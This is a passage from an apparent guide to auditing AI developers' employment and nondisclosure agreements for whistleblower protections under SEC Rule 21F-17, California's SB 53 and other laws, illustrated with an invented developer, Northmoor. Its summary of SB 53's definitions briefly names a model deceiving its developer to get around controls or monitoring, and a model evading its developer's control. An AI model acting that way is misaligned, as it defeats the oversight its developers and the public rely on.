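In July 2024, two months after Vox published OpenAI's exit papers, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had written to Gary Gensler, who then chaired the SEC. They complained about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements, and alleged four faults:

- The nondisparagement clauses had no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
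- Staff needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Staff had to waive whistleblower awards.

The first allegation resembles the problem in D. E. Shaw's agreements, except that it concerns a ban on criticism rather than on disclosure. The second describes the same problem as in KBR's agreement, and the fourth the same as in Monolith's. The third has no close match in the table, but it raises a difficulty because an employee who believes that her contract breaks the rule has to show the contract to someone.

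The secrecy paragraph in OpenAI's General Release supports the third allegation. The release gives less support to the first two, because it let former employees give information to state and federal agencies. The whistleblowers may have had other agreements in mind, since their complaint covered much more than exit documents. An exemption for reports wouldn't rebut the fourth allegation, because Foot Locker's agreement also had such an exemption.

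OpenAI replied at the time that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its exit process. That reply does not settle whether the older agreements broke the rule.

The SEC has announced no order against OpenAI under the rule. The agency doesn't normally announce when it closes an inquiry without bringing charges, so the lack of an order doesn't mean it cleared OpenAI. The complaint doesn't prove a violation either, and is mainly useful to auditors as a list of things to look for in other developers' contracts.

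### A safety concern inside the rule and one outside it

Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC about possible securities law violations, so whether it helps someone with a safety concern can depend on what the company has told its investors.

In this invented example, Northmoor is selling new shares and tells investors in a presentation that every model it has released passed an outside safety test. Ines, who ran the company's side of the last test, knows that the model failed and that managers released it anyway. Investors would probably care about this, so Northmoor may have committed a securities violation by misleading them to sell shares. Ines is allowed to report this to SEC staff.

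Three of the Northmoor terms from earlier would then be in trouble:

- Her nondisclosure clause covers the test result and has no exemption for the SEC, which is D. E. Shaw's fault in a plainer form.
- The policy that she must refer all contact with officials to the Communications team puts the company between her and the SEC's staff, much as KBR's form did.
- The separation agreement would make her give up any award. If the SEC collected $20 million because of her information, her share could be between $2 million and $6 million.

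The auditor can record all three terms as faults even if Northmoor has never misled an investor, because they would interfere with a report to the SEC about any securities violation.

In a second version of the example, Northmoor tells its investors, accurately and in full, that the model failed the test and that it is going ahead with the release. Ines still thinks the model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, and she wants to warn a government body that deals with such attacks. The danger is the same, but Rule 21F-17 does not help her because nobody has deceived investors and she has no other reason to suspect a securities violation.

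The case would be harder to judge if Northmoor had simply left the failed test out of its presentation. Whether that misled investors would depend on what else they heard. Ines wouldn't have to resolve that before contacting the SEC, because the rule covers communications about possible violations.

Northmoor could fix all three terms and still not protect her. Suppose it copied KBR's corrected wording, which lets staff report possible violations of federal law to any government agency. That wording is broader than Rule 21F-17 requires, since it isn't limited to the SEC or to securities, but it wouldn't protect her if releasing the model is lawful.

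## Checking agreements against California's SB 53

Rule 21F-17 did not help Ines when Northmoor told its investors the truth about a dangerous model and then lawfully released it. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects some reports of danger even if the company has broken no law. Most of the act requires AI developers to publish information about how they manage risk, but its whistleblower provisions, in Labor Code sections 1107 to 1107.2, explicitly restrict contracts.

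### Which companies, staff and dangers count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can become a frontier developer by continuing to train an older model. A *large frontier developer* also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The bill's limits on contracts apply to frontier developers of any size.

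According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as a large one. That count relied on public information and will have gone out of date quickly, so an auditor should ask the company for its computing and revenue figures.

A *covered employee* is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

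- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, causing death, injury or property loss;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

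No incident has to have happened. An employee qualifies if her job includes dealing with the risk of one.

SB 53 defines *catastrophic risk* more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that is already public in a similar form. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

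Under this definition, Ines might still have no protection. She feared that the model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, but the definition excludes attacks that a person directs, however large. An earlier draft of the bill would have suited her better. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that the March 2025 draft listed cyberattacks without any condition about human oversight.

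### Four questions for each clause

Section 1107.1(a) forbids a frontier developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents a protected disclosure. An auditor can test a clause by asking four questions about what it blocks.

1. **Who is speaking?** She must be a covered employee.
2. **What is she disclosing?** It must be information about a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act's transparency rules.
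3. **Who receives it?** The permitted recipients are the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, and another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.
4. **What does she believe?** She needs reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals the danger or the violation. She doesn't have to be right.

If a disclosure passes all four and the clause would stop it, the clause is a fault. Northmoor's nondisclosure clause and Communications policy, both faults under Rule 21F-17, are also faults here because neither exempts disclosures to the Attorney General.

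The auditor should also read internal rules. A rule that staff may discuss a project only with their own team could keep a researcher from reporting a problem to a covered employee on another team who has the power to fix it. Agreements signed before 2026 also need checking, because the ban covers enforcing a contract as well as entering into one.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise these concerns internally. An agreement that required staff to sign every safety complaint would contradict that requirement. A duty to exhaust internal channels before approaching the Attorney General would conflict with section 1107.1(a), which doesn't require employees to report internally first.

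### Contracts that block reports of illegal conduct

Section 1107.1(b) is a separate ban and needs its own test. It bars a frontier developer from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a disclosure protected by Labor Code section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. That law, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), covers employees in every industry but protects only reports of illegal conduct. It bars employers from using a "rule, regulation, or policy" to block such reports and doesn't mention contracts. SB 53 added a ban on such contracts, but only for covered employees.

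| | Section 1107.1(a) | Section 1107.1(b) with section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules | Violation of any state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule |
| Outside recipients | Attorney General or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry |
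| What the company may not do | Make, adopt, enforce or enter into the term | Enter into the contract |
| Trade secrets | No exception in the text | Section 1102.5 has an exception for trade secret confidentiality |

The last row could matter a great deal at an AI developer. Suppose a covered employee wants to report fraud, and her evidence includes details of how the company trains its models. The company could argue that section 1102.5 doesn't protect the disclosure and that a contract can therefore lawfully block it. It would have no such exception if she were reporting a violation of SB 53 under section 1107.1(a). The auditor should therefore test each nondisclosure clause against both provisions and record the results separately.

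### Evidence that staff received notice

Every frontier developer must give its covered employees clear notice of their rights. It can do this by displaying a notice at every workplace, giving an equivalent to new covered employees and periodically sending one to those who work remotely. Alternatively, it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure that all of them receive and acknowledge it. The auditor should ask for:

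- the company's list of covered employees, with the criteria and job descriptions it used to draw up the list;
- every version of the notice since January 2026;
- for displayed notices, the locations and dates, plus records of what new and remote staff received;
- for annual notices, the sending records and an acknowledgement from each person;
- any training slides or manager guidance that explain who has these rights.

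The first item is the most useful. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a checklist for company lawyers, tells them to identify covered employees and track compliance for existing and new staff, so a careful company should have a list. If Northmoor's list has 60 names and the auditor finds 75 people whose job descriptions include safety-risk duties, 15 people may have missed a notice they were entitled to. (These figures are invented.)

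The auditor must also check that the notice is the right one. California's general workplace poster about section 1102.5, reproduced in CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, tells employees about reporting legal violations. A company that displays only this poster hasn't told its safety staff that they may report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

### Four people with the same clause

Suppose a test shows that a new model from Northmoor, a large frontier developer, gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, enough to put thousands of people at risk. Northmoor releases the model anyway, and we assume the release breaks no law. Four people know about the test, and all have signed the same nondisclosure clause.

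Ines, an alignment researcher, studies whether models behave as their developers intend, and she ran the test. She is a covered employee because her job is to assess this kind of risk. She may take the result to the Attorney General, and the clause that forbids this violates section 1107.1(a).

Owen, a product engineer who builds the billing page, is almost certainly not covered, and section 1102.5 doesn't help him because nobody has broken a law. If he also maintained the filter that blocks questions about weapons, he would have a good argument that he was "addressing" the risk. LawAI thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, and notes that a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security. A narrow reading would include only the safety team, or even only some of its members. The auditor should therefore judge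 coverage by people's duties rather than their titles.

Lucia is a contractor who tests models for dangerous behaviour. SB 53 protects employees, and LawAI thinks it doesn't cover contractors, though one who works full-time for a single company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* advises developers to review contractors' agreements too, because California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies responsible as joint employers. An auditor should find out who employs Lucia and how she works before deciding that the law doesn't apply to her.

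Harriet does the same work as Ines, but she is based in London and English law governs her contract. According to LawAI, the California Labor Code applies only to employment contracts governed by California law. A reviewer therefore needs to check Harriet's clause against English law, even though its wording is identical to Ines's.

The answers would change if Northmoor had promised in its published safety framework not to release such a model. A large frontier developer must comply with its own framework, so the release would violate SB 53. Owen could then report it to a government agency, and section 1102.5 would protect him from retaliation. His nondisclosure clause would remain a problem, because the ban on contracts in section 1107.1(b) applies only to covered employees. He could argue that a form every employee signs is a "policy", but the text is unclear on that point. Northmoor could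 avoid most of these distinctions by giving all four people the same right to report.

Ines's protection under SB 53 is less certain once she leaves, because the definition of a covered employee refers to "an employee" and doesn't mention former ones. A separation agreement she signs on her last day is easier to challenge under the law than one she signs a week later, so an auditor should record when departing staff usually sign.

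### Does a clause that discourages a report "prevent" it?

The SEC's rule forbids companies to "impede" a report, while SB 53 uses the stronger word "prevents". *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) points out that SB 53 bans only agreements that prevent covered employees from making a disclosure.

An award waiver shows the difficulty, because in ordinary English it doesn't prevent Ines from reporting. A duty to tell Northmoor about any report is harder to classify. SB 53 lets covered employees use California's whistleblower hotline, and according to the Senate committee's analysis, the Attorney General must keep callers' identities confidential during the initial review. Ines could still call if she obeyed her contract, but she would lose the benefit of that confidentiality.

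Clawbacks raise a different issue because section 1107.1(a) also covers retaliation for a disclosure. If Northmoor cancelled Ines's vested units because she had written to the Attorney General, she would have a strong claim. It is less clear whether Northmoor violates the law just by having the power to cancel them.

The best argument for reading "prevents" broadly is that SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and the prospect of losing $1 million can stop a person as effectively as a prohibition. However, the act also directs courts to consider the "chilling effect on other covered employees" when deciding whether to issue a temporary order. The Legislature evidently knew how to refer to discouragement, yet it used "prevents" for contracts. Until a court decides, the auditor can confidently call such a term a deterrent clause but should describe the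 SB 53 violation only as arguable.

### Journalists, legislators and outside evaluators

A contract that forbids Ines to speak to a journalist doesn't violate section 1107.1. LawAI notes that the act doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. Outside evaluators aren't on the act's list of recipients for protected reports either. Ines could tell the Attorney General that Northmoor had hidden a failed test from an evaluator, but SB 53 would not protect her for telling the evaluator.

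Protection for reports to legislators is less clear. The act doesn't define "federal authority", and both LawAI and Luskin doubt that it clearly includes members of Congress. State legislators aren't among the listed recipients for reports of dangers that break no law, although the Attorney General may pass a covered employee's report to them. Section 1102.5 protects testimony about illegal conduct to a public body holding a hearing, which could well include a legislative committee.

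Luskin also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This should rarely affect an audit, because the hotline in the same section belongs to California's Attorney General, and the US Attorney General would presumably count as a federal authority anyway.

An odder gap is that section 1107.1(a) doesn't list California's Office of Emergency Services as a recipient, even though the office takes reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. Ines is therefore protected when reporting to the office only if she is reporting a violation of law.

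### The harm threshold and the case for a narrow law

LawAI worries most that staff can't calculate whether a danger is big enough to meet the law's threshold. A researcher may have good evidence that a safeguard fails without knowing how many people would be harmed. LawAI describes the threshold in terms of deaths, but serious injuries also count, which makes it somewhat easier to reach. It is still far higher than the threshold in New York's general whistleblower law, which LawAI says can cover significant harm to one person.

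The single-incident condition also excludes some large harms. If a model helped 20 groups make a toxin and each group injured 10 people, there would be 200 victims but no single incident with more than 50. A researcher's report warning of this pattern might not be protected.

Luskin goes further and argues that whistleblowers would have to show more than a good-faith belief, making successful claims very difficult. She is right that good faith isn't enough, but the law requires only reasonable cause to believe, a standard LawAI considers favourable to whistleblowers and consistent with existing California law. Claims are difficult because the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the harm would be large enough, would come from a single incident and would involve the specified type of conduct.

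The Senate draft of SB 53 protected all employees, though it set a higher threshold than the final law, at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Its sponsors warned that "company contracts may prevent them from reporting concerns". A later draft, described in a California Legislature analysis, extended the ban to contracts and still protected employees generally. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments then narrowed who was eligible for protection.

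There are reasons for SB 53's narrowness. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and another California Legislature analysis calls SB 53 "very light-touch" by comparison. According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, SB 53's authors cut it back to address opponents' concerns, for example by dropping independent audits. LawAI accepts that limiting reports of catastrophic risk to people who work on those risks should make the reports better informed. *More on SB 53*, a blog post, argues that the whistleblower provisions have "serious side-effects" and that California already had significant general protections.

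That last point is weak for the cases that matter most, since the general protections don't cover dangers that break no law. The argument about informed reports is better, but it supports the high threshold less than it supports limiting who may report. Ines would be reporting the result to officials or her own managers rather than publishing it, so a mistaken warning about 40 possible deaths would do limited damage.

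### Enforcement up to December 2026

No court ruling or public enforcement action under sections 1107 to 1107.2 was known by December 2026. A former xAI engineer has sued in California state court over a similar issue, claiming that the company fired him for raising concerns about safety, bias and other risks of its chatbot, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Bias would not by itself be a catastrophic risk, so the case could depend largely on other laws.

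National Law Review explains that covered employees can sue, whereas only the Attorney General can enforce the transparency rules. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The $1 million penalty applies to violations of the transparency rules. LawAI puts the penalty for violating whistleblower protections at up to $10,000, and expects lawsuits for damages to deter large developers more than the fine would.

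*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in in July fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI asked in August for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. To be protected under SB 53, a covered employee who warned of the break-in would therefore have needed reasonable cause to expect catastrophic harm. If California adopted the proposal, developers would have more legal duties, and staff could safely report breaches of them.

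There is still little official guidance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats basic matters such as which companies the law should cover as choices that California still has to make. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of frontier developer and large frontier developer by 1 January 2027, so an auditor should check the definitions again after that date.

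The Attorney General's annual summaries of covered employees' reports also begin on 1 January 2027. They will contain only anonymised, combined information, and the individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. An auditor therefore can't expect to learn how many reports came from a particular developer.

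## Choosing further criteria from other laws and company commitments

An auditor who applied only Rule 21F-17 and SB 53 would pass some clauses that keep people silent. At Northmoor, neither protects Owen or Harriet if they report a dangerous but lawful release, and Ines is protected only if the danger meets SB 53's threshold. The auditor can fill some of these gaps with other laws and the company's own promises.

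| Criterion | Effect on contracts | Whom it protects | Does it reach a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US, 2016) | Requires a notice of immunity in confidentiality agreements | Employees, contractors and consultants | No |
| *McLaren Macomb* (US labour board, 2023) | Forbids severance terms that broadly restrict talk about working conditions | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors or managers | Only if it affects working conditions |
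| California Government Code section 12964.5 | Forbids terms that stop people disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace | Current and departing employees | No |
| Employment Rights Act 1996, section 43J (UK) | Voids a term so far as it blocks a protected disclosure | Current and former workers, including some contractors | Yes, if it threatens someone's health or safety |
| New York Labor Law section 740 | No general rule on contract wording; forbids retaliation | Current and former employees, some contractors | Yes, if "substantial and specific" |
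| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Would prevent contracts from waiving its protections | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, if "substantial and specific" |

### Three American rules on contract wording

The Defend Trade Secrets Act provides the quickest test. Ines can't use its immunity to report a danger that breaks no law, but the act also requires employers to include a notice of the immunity, or a reference to a separate reporting policy, in any contract that governs confidential information. Northmoor's nondisclosure clause contains neither. The requirement applies to contracts made or updated after the act became law on 11 May 2016. It also covers contractors, so the agreement Lucia signed needs the notice too.

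This is a real fault, though the penalty is mild. If Northmoor sued Ines under the act, it couldn't recover extra damages or its legal fees from her, but the clause itself would remain in force. The immunity covers only liability under trade secret law, so the company might still argue that she had broken her contract.

*McLaren Macomb* concerns the right of employees to act together over their working conditions. A Michigan hospital offered severance pay to 11 workers it was laying off, under an agreement that included confidentiality and nondisparagement terms. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces this right, ruled that merely offering those terms was unlawful. An auditor therefore needs no evidence that anyone signed or that the company sued.

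The decision is weaker support than it was in 2023. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in 2024 without endorsing all of the Board's reasoning, and in February 2025 the agency's acting general counsel withdrew a memo interpreting the decision broadly. Neither step overruled the decision, but the Board often reverses its own precedents after a new president takes office, so an auditor should confirm the decision's standing when she writes her report. She should also apply it narrowly. Ines and her colleagues would be discussing working conditions if they complained that their team was too small to test models without working through the night, but probably not if they warned that the model endangers strangers.

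California's section 12964.5 covers more staff and more audiences. An employer may not use a separation agreement, or a nondisparagement clause imposed as a condition of employment, to stop someone disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. These include harassment, discrimination and any other conduct that the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. The section doesn't limit whom the employee may tell, so it covers disclosures to journalists. If a clause restricts what staff may disclose about workplace conditions, the employer must add a sentence preserving this right, in substantially the words that the section prescribes.

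Northmoor's nondisparagement clause lacks that sentence, so Owen as well as Ines would count the omission as a fault. The section still permits a general release of claims and lets a company protect confidential information that doesn't involve unlawful acts. It also requires employers to give departing staff at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline in 2024 would usually have met that minimum, though perhaps not in a week with a public holiday.

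### Harriet's contract under English law

Harriet signed the same nondisclosure clause as Ines, but English law treats it differently. Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer to the extent that it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. Her disclosure can qualify if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger. The danger need not involve a breach of the law or a minimum number of victims.

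She can report to her employer, or to a regulator on an official list if the concern falls within that regulator's remit. She can also go to a journalist, but the conditions are much stricter. For instance, she must not act for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable in the circumstances.

However, section 43J leaves the rest of the clause in force and doesn't penalize an employer for writing it. Harriet would have to know the statute to realize that part of her contract was void. The section also protects only disclosures of information, so it may not help someone who just wants to say that Northmoor is reckless. That limits its use against a lifetime ban on criticism like the one in Google DeepMind's British contracts. An auditor should record such a clause as partly void and still count it as a deterrent clause.

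Article 24 of the EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive requires member states to ensure that no agreement can waive the rights the directive grants.

### The federal bill

Six senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the Office of Senator Chris Coons blames AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements for a "chilling effect" on reports to the federal government.

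The bill protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. It also protects reports of an "AI violation", which covers breaches of federal law connected with AI and any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Ines could therefore report that Northmoor had released a dangerous model, even if the release was legal, and she wouldn't have to estimate how many people it would harm. She could tell a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or her own managers.

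Bullock and Arnold point out that the bill does not protect disclosures to the media and probably does not protect reports about highly speculative harms. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly doubts that a test based on public health would clearly cover less familiar risks, such as AI persuasion.

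Under section 3(c), the bill's rights and remedies "may not be waived or altered by any contract", policy or condition of employment, including an agreement to arbitrate first. This would resolve much of the problem of nondisclosure agreements, though Bullock and Arnold think it clearly resolves the problem. If Northmoor fired Ines for a protected report, it couldn't use her contract to deny her the bill's remedies, which include reinstatement and double back pay.

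But these rights only protect staff against retaliation. Unlike SB 53, the bill doesn't forbid a company to put a blocking clause in a contract, and no agency would fine the company for the wording alone, as the SEC does. So Northmoor could leave the clause in its forms, and it would still deter staff.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, considers the bill strong but finds that it could leave out evaluators hired to test models and employees who report violations of state AI law. The second gap would affect an employee who reports a breach of SB 53's transparency rules, unless the breach also involves a federal violation or a specific danger. The 2025 text already names independent contractors, including former ones, although Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with extending protection to contractors. Coverage is less clear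 for an evaluator who works for an outside firm, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person for the work.

Senators Grassley and Coons offered that later version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A defence bill passes almost every year, so legislators often attach proposals to it to get a vote. This one became unusually contentious because of the war in Iran. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in July, a week before the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

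In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that a single objection can stop. The bill was still pending on 5 November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). The defence bill was also unfinished on 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers still trying to add chip export limits to it.

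At the start of December 2026, the federal protections were not law. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce a new bill. Until a bill passes, an auditor can compare a contract with the bill's text but can't report a violation of it.

### New York, Illinois and the laws about auditors

New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most capable AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does not ban restrictive employment contracts, and legislators removed whistleblower protections from an earlier draft. Staff in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740, which is why Sayidali and colleagues treat the state as an exception to the usual focus on legal violations. Section 740 would help Owen if he worked there and Northmoor fired him for reporting a dangerous release. It is less useful to an auditor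 assessing the clause that discouraged him from reporting.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). An audit requirement doesn't restrict what an employment contract may contain, so an auditor should cite SB 315 against a clause only if she can point to a provision that forbids it. But if the annual audit tests whether a developer follows its own safety policy, and that policy includes a promise about employment contracts, the audit should also check the contracts.

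California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, would require people who audit AI systems to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct. It would not require developers to hire auditors. Anyone planning to review contracts in California should check the bill's current status and whether their work would count as an audit under it.

According to the Associated Press, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee in the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. An auditor could reasonably ask a signatory to include employment agreements in that work, but the accord gives her no legal power to demand them.

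Congress could change this list. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year and would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The final wording would determine whether the act removes SB 53's limits on contracts. By November, one of the draft's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, was reworking a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws.

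### What developers have promised

Published promises can cover statements that no law protects. The best example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how the company will manage the risks of its models. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised not to impose nondisparagement obligations on employees, candidates or former employees in a way that could impede or discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. It also promised that no such clause would stop anyone from revealing that the clause existed.

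This is stricter than SB 53 because it protects public criticism, covers all staff and applies even when the danger isn't catastrophic. It also refers to discouragement, so an auditor doesn't have to argue about whether a clause "prevents" a report. The secrecy paragraph in OpenAI's 2024 release would have been hard to reconcile with this standard.

Anthropic rewrote the policy extensively in February 2026, as version 3.0, so the auditor should check whether the current text still contains the nondisparagement promise. She should then judge each agreement against the version in force when the employee signed. If Anthropic has removed the promise, her report should say so, but a restrictive agreement from 2025 would still have broken it.

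OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit papers. Transformer describes the policy as quite general, with little detail about protections for people who report concerns, and objects that reports go through the legal team, which would also defend the company. A vague policy is a poor criterion because few contracts could contradict it. OpenAI's specific promise in May 2024 not to cancel vested equity is much easier to test, since the auditor can check whether the current equity documents still allow cancellation. Bullock and Arnold note that the company's promises did not change the law, so any developer could again propose terms like those in the exit papers.

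AIWI's *AI Companies* rates six developers on openness about their whistleblowing systems and lists only OpenAI's full policy as public. The other five, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, had disclosed only that they had a policy. Transformer reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its policy, so Anthropic's rating may be out of date.

These ratings are part of a campaign that AIWI launched with the support of more than 30 organisations and experts. Its minimum demand, "Level 1", is the full policy, including whom it protects, what they may report and how to report outside the company. "Level 2" adds evidence of how the system works, such as the number of reports and the share of whistleblowers who later left. None of the six had reached Level 2.

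AIWI argues that these policies contain no trade secrets, and that companies in other industries, such as the chip-equipment maker ASML, already publish theirs. That seems right, and publication would help an auditor compare the policy with the contracts. But the ratings measure only openness, so a company could score well with a policy that protects almost nobody. AIWI also wants policies to state whether they create rights that individuals can enforce. An auditor should look for that statement first, because it helps her judge whether staff would have a legal remedy if the company broke its policy.

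### Reporting a broken promise

Suppose that Northmoor announced on its website on 3 March 2026 that it would never restrict public criticism of its safety work. Two findings from its contracts might read:

> The nondisclosure clause stops covered employees from telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger. In our view, it violates Labor Code section 1107.1(a). Northmoor should stop using it and tell everyone who signed it that the clause does not apply to these reports.

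> The nondisparagement clause stops former staff from criticising lawful safety decisions in public. This contradicts Northmoor's statement of 3 March 2026. We found no law that forbids this restriction. Northmoor should remove it or publicly withdraw the statement.

The second finding doesn't use the word "violation", and it leaves the company a choice that the first can't. The same clause also lacks the sentence about unlawful acts that California requires, which needs a separate legal finding. If the auditor merged the two findings, Northmoor could add that sentence and claim to have fixed everything, while former staff still couldn't criticise a lawful release.

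The category of a broken promise can depend on where the company made it. Breaking a promise made in a safety framework may also violate SB 53, and breaking one made to investors may also violate securities law. The auditor should record the document containing each promise, its date and its audience, and ask a lawyer about any promise in a framework, a contract or an investor presentation.

Broken promises are also a hard basis for comparing developers, because a company that has promised nothing has none to break. Counting them would favour the most secretive developer. For a company without commitments, the auditor can use the "Right to Warn" principles or AIWI's Level 1 as benchmarks, provided she labels the result as a shortfall from good practice.

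## Assembling the full set of documents

An auditor who asks for a company's employment agreements will often get the current templates, the blank forms that staff sign today. These leave out older agreements, which still bind the people who signed them. Someone who left Northmoor in 2023 signed that year's version, and her lawyer may have negotiated changes that appear in no template.

Templates can also differ from what the company tells its staff. In March 2017, D. E. Shaw emailed all its employees to confirm that no agreement or policy stopped them from contacting regulators. But it added similar wording to its employment agreements only about two years later, after the SEC had begun investigating, according to Practical Law's *Expert Q&A* (2023), an interview with employment lawyers. An auditor who read only the email, or only the corrected template, would have missed the problem. The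 law firm Venable (2016) advised companies to review past severance agreements too.

### What SEC examiners ask for

The SEC's notice *Examining Whistleblower Rule Compliance* (24 October 2016) provides a useful starting list. To check whether investment advisers and broker-dealers complied with Rule 21F-17, SEC examiners read compliance manuals, codes of ethics, employment agreements and severance agreements, among other things.

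Most of the wording SEC examiners looked for matches the faults in the agency's enforcement cases, such as award waivers and demands for company consent. WilmerHale's *SEC Examiners Focus on Investment Adviser and Broker-Dealer Compliance With Whistleblower Rules* (2016) mentions one variation, a statement that the employee has not assisted in any investigation of the company. Such a statement would expose someone who had never filed a complaint but had answered an official's questions. The examiners were citing firms for deficiencies and referring some to the SEC's enforcement staff.

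The law firm AHBL describes five early cases, none of which was over a contract that employees sign when they join. In four, the document at fault was a severance or separation agreement, and in the fifth it was KBR's form for witnesses in internal investigations.

The notice concerned financial firms that register with the SEC, so most AI developers will never face this kind of examination. Its list also doesn't name equity plans or tender documents, which an auditor can't leave out after OpenAI's experience in 2024. Practical Law adds offer letters, settlements, training materials and agreements with contractors, consultants and customers, but doesn't list equity documents either. An AI developer needs a longer inventory:

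| Documents | Who usually has them | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offer letters and employment contracts | Personnel department | Terms that people accept when they apply |
| Confidentiality and inventions agreements | Personnel department | New versions that staff signed after a promotion or merger |
| Handbooks, codes of conduct, information-handling policies and training slides | Personnel, security and communications teams | Rules that exist only on an internal web page |
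| Onboarding acknowledgements | Training software | The text behind the "I agree" button on the day someone clicked it |
| Equity plans, grant notices and holding-company agreements | Finance department or an outside administrator | Amendments that took effect without a new signature |
| Tender documents | Finance department or outside lawyers | Promises that sellers made in order to take part |
| Investigation forms | Legal department | Optional forms in the back of a manual |
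| Separation agreements | Personnel department | Offers that nobody signed |
| Side letters, which change the terms for one person | Executives' offices | Promises in an email |
| Settlements | Legal department or outside lawyers | Agreements with people who still work there |
| Contractor, consultant and agency contracts | Purchasing department | The agency's own contract with the worker |

The last row matters for Lucia, the contractor who tests Northmoor's models. If an agency supplies her, Northmoor's contract is with the agency. The promise that restricts what she can say may be in a separate contract between her and the agency, so the auditor needs both contracts.

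She also needs every version of each document, from every company in the group and every country where it employs people. If Northmoor has three employing companies and each has used four versions of its separation agreement, that row alone contains 12 texts. A register of when each version was in use helps to reveal gaps. For example, if one version went out of use in March 2024 and the next came into use that June, the auditor should ask what people who left in April and May signed.

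### How to find what is missing

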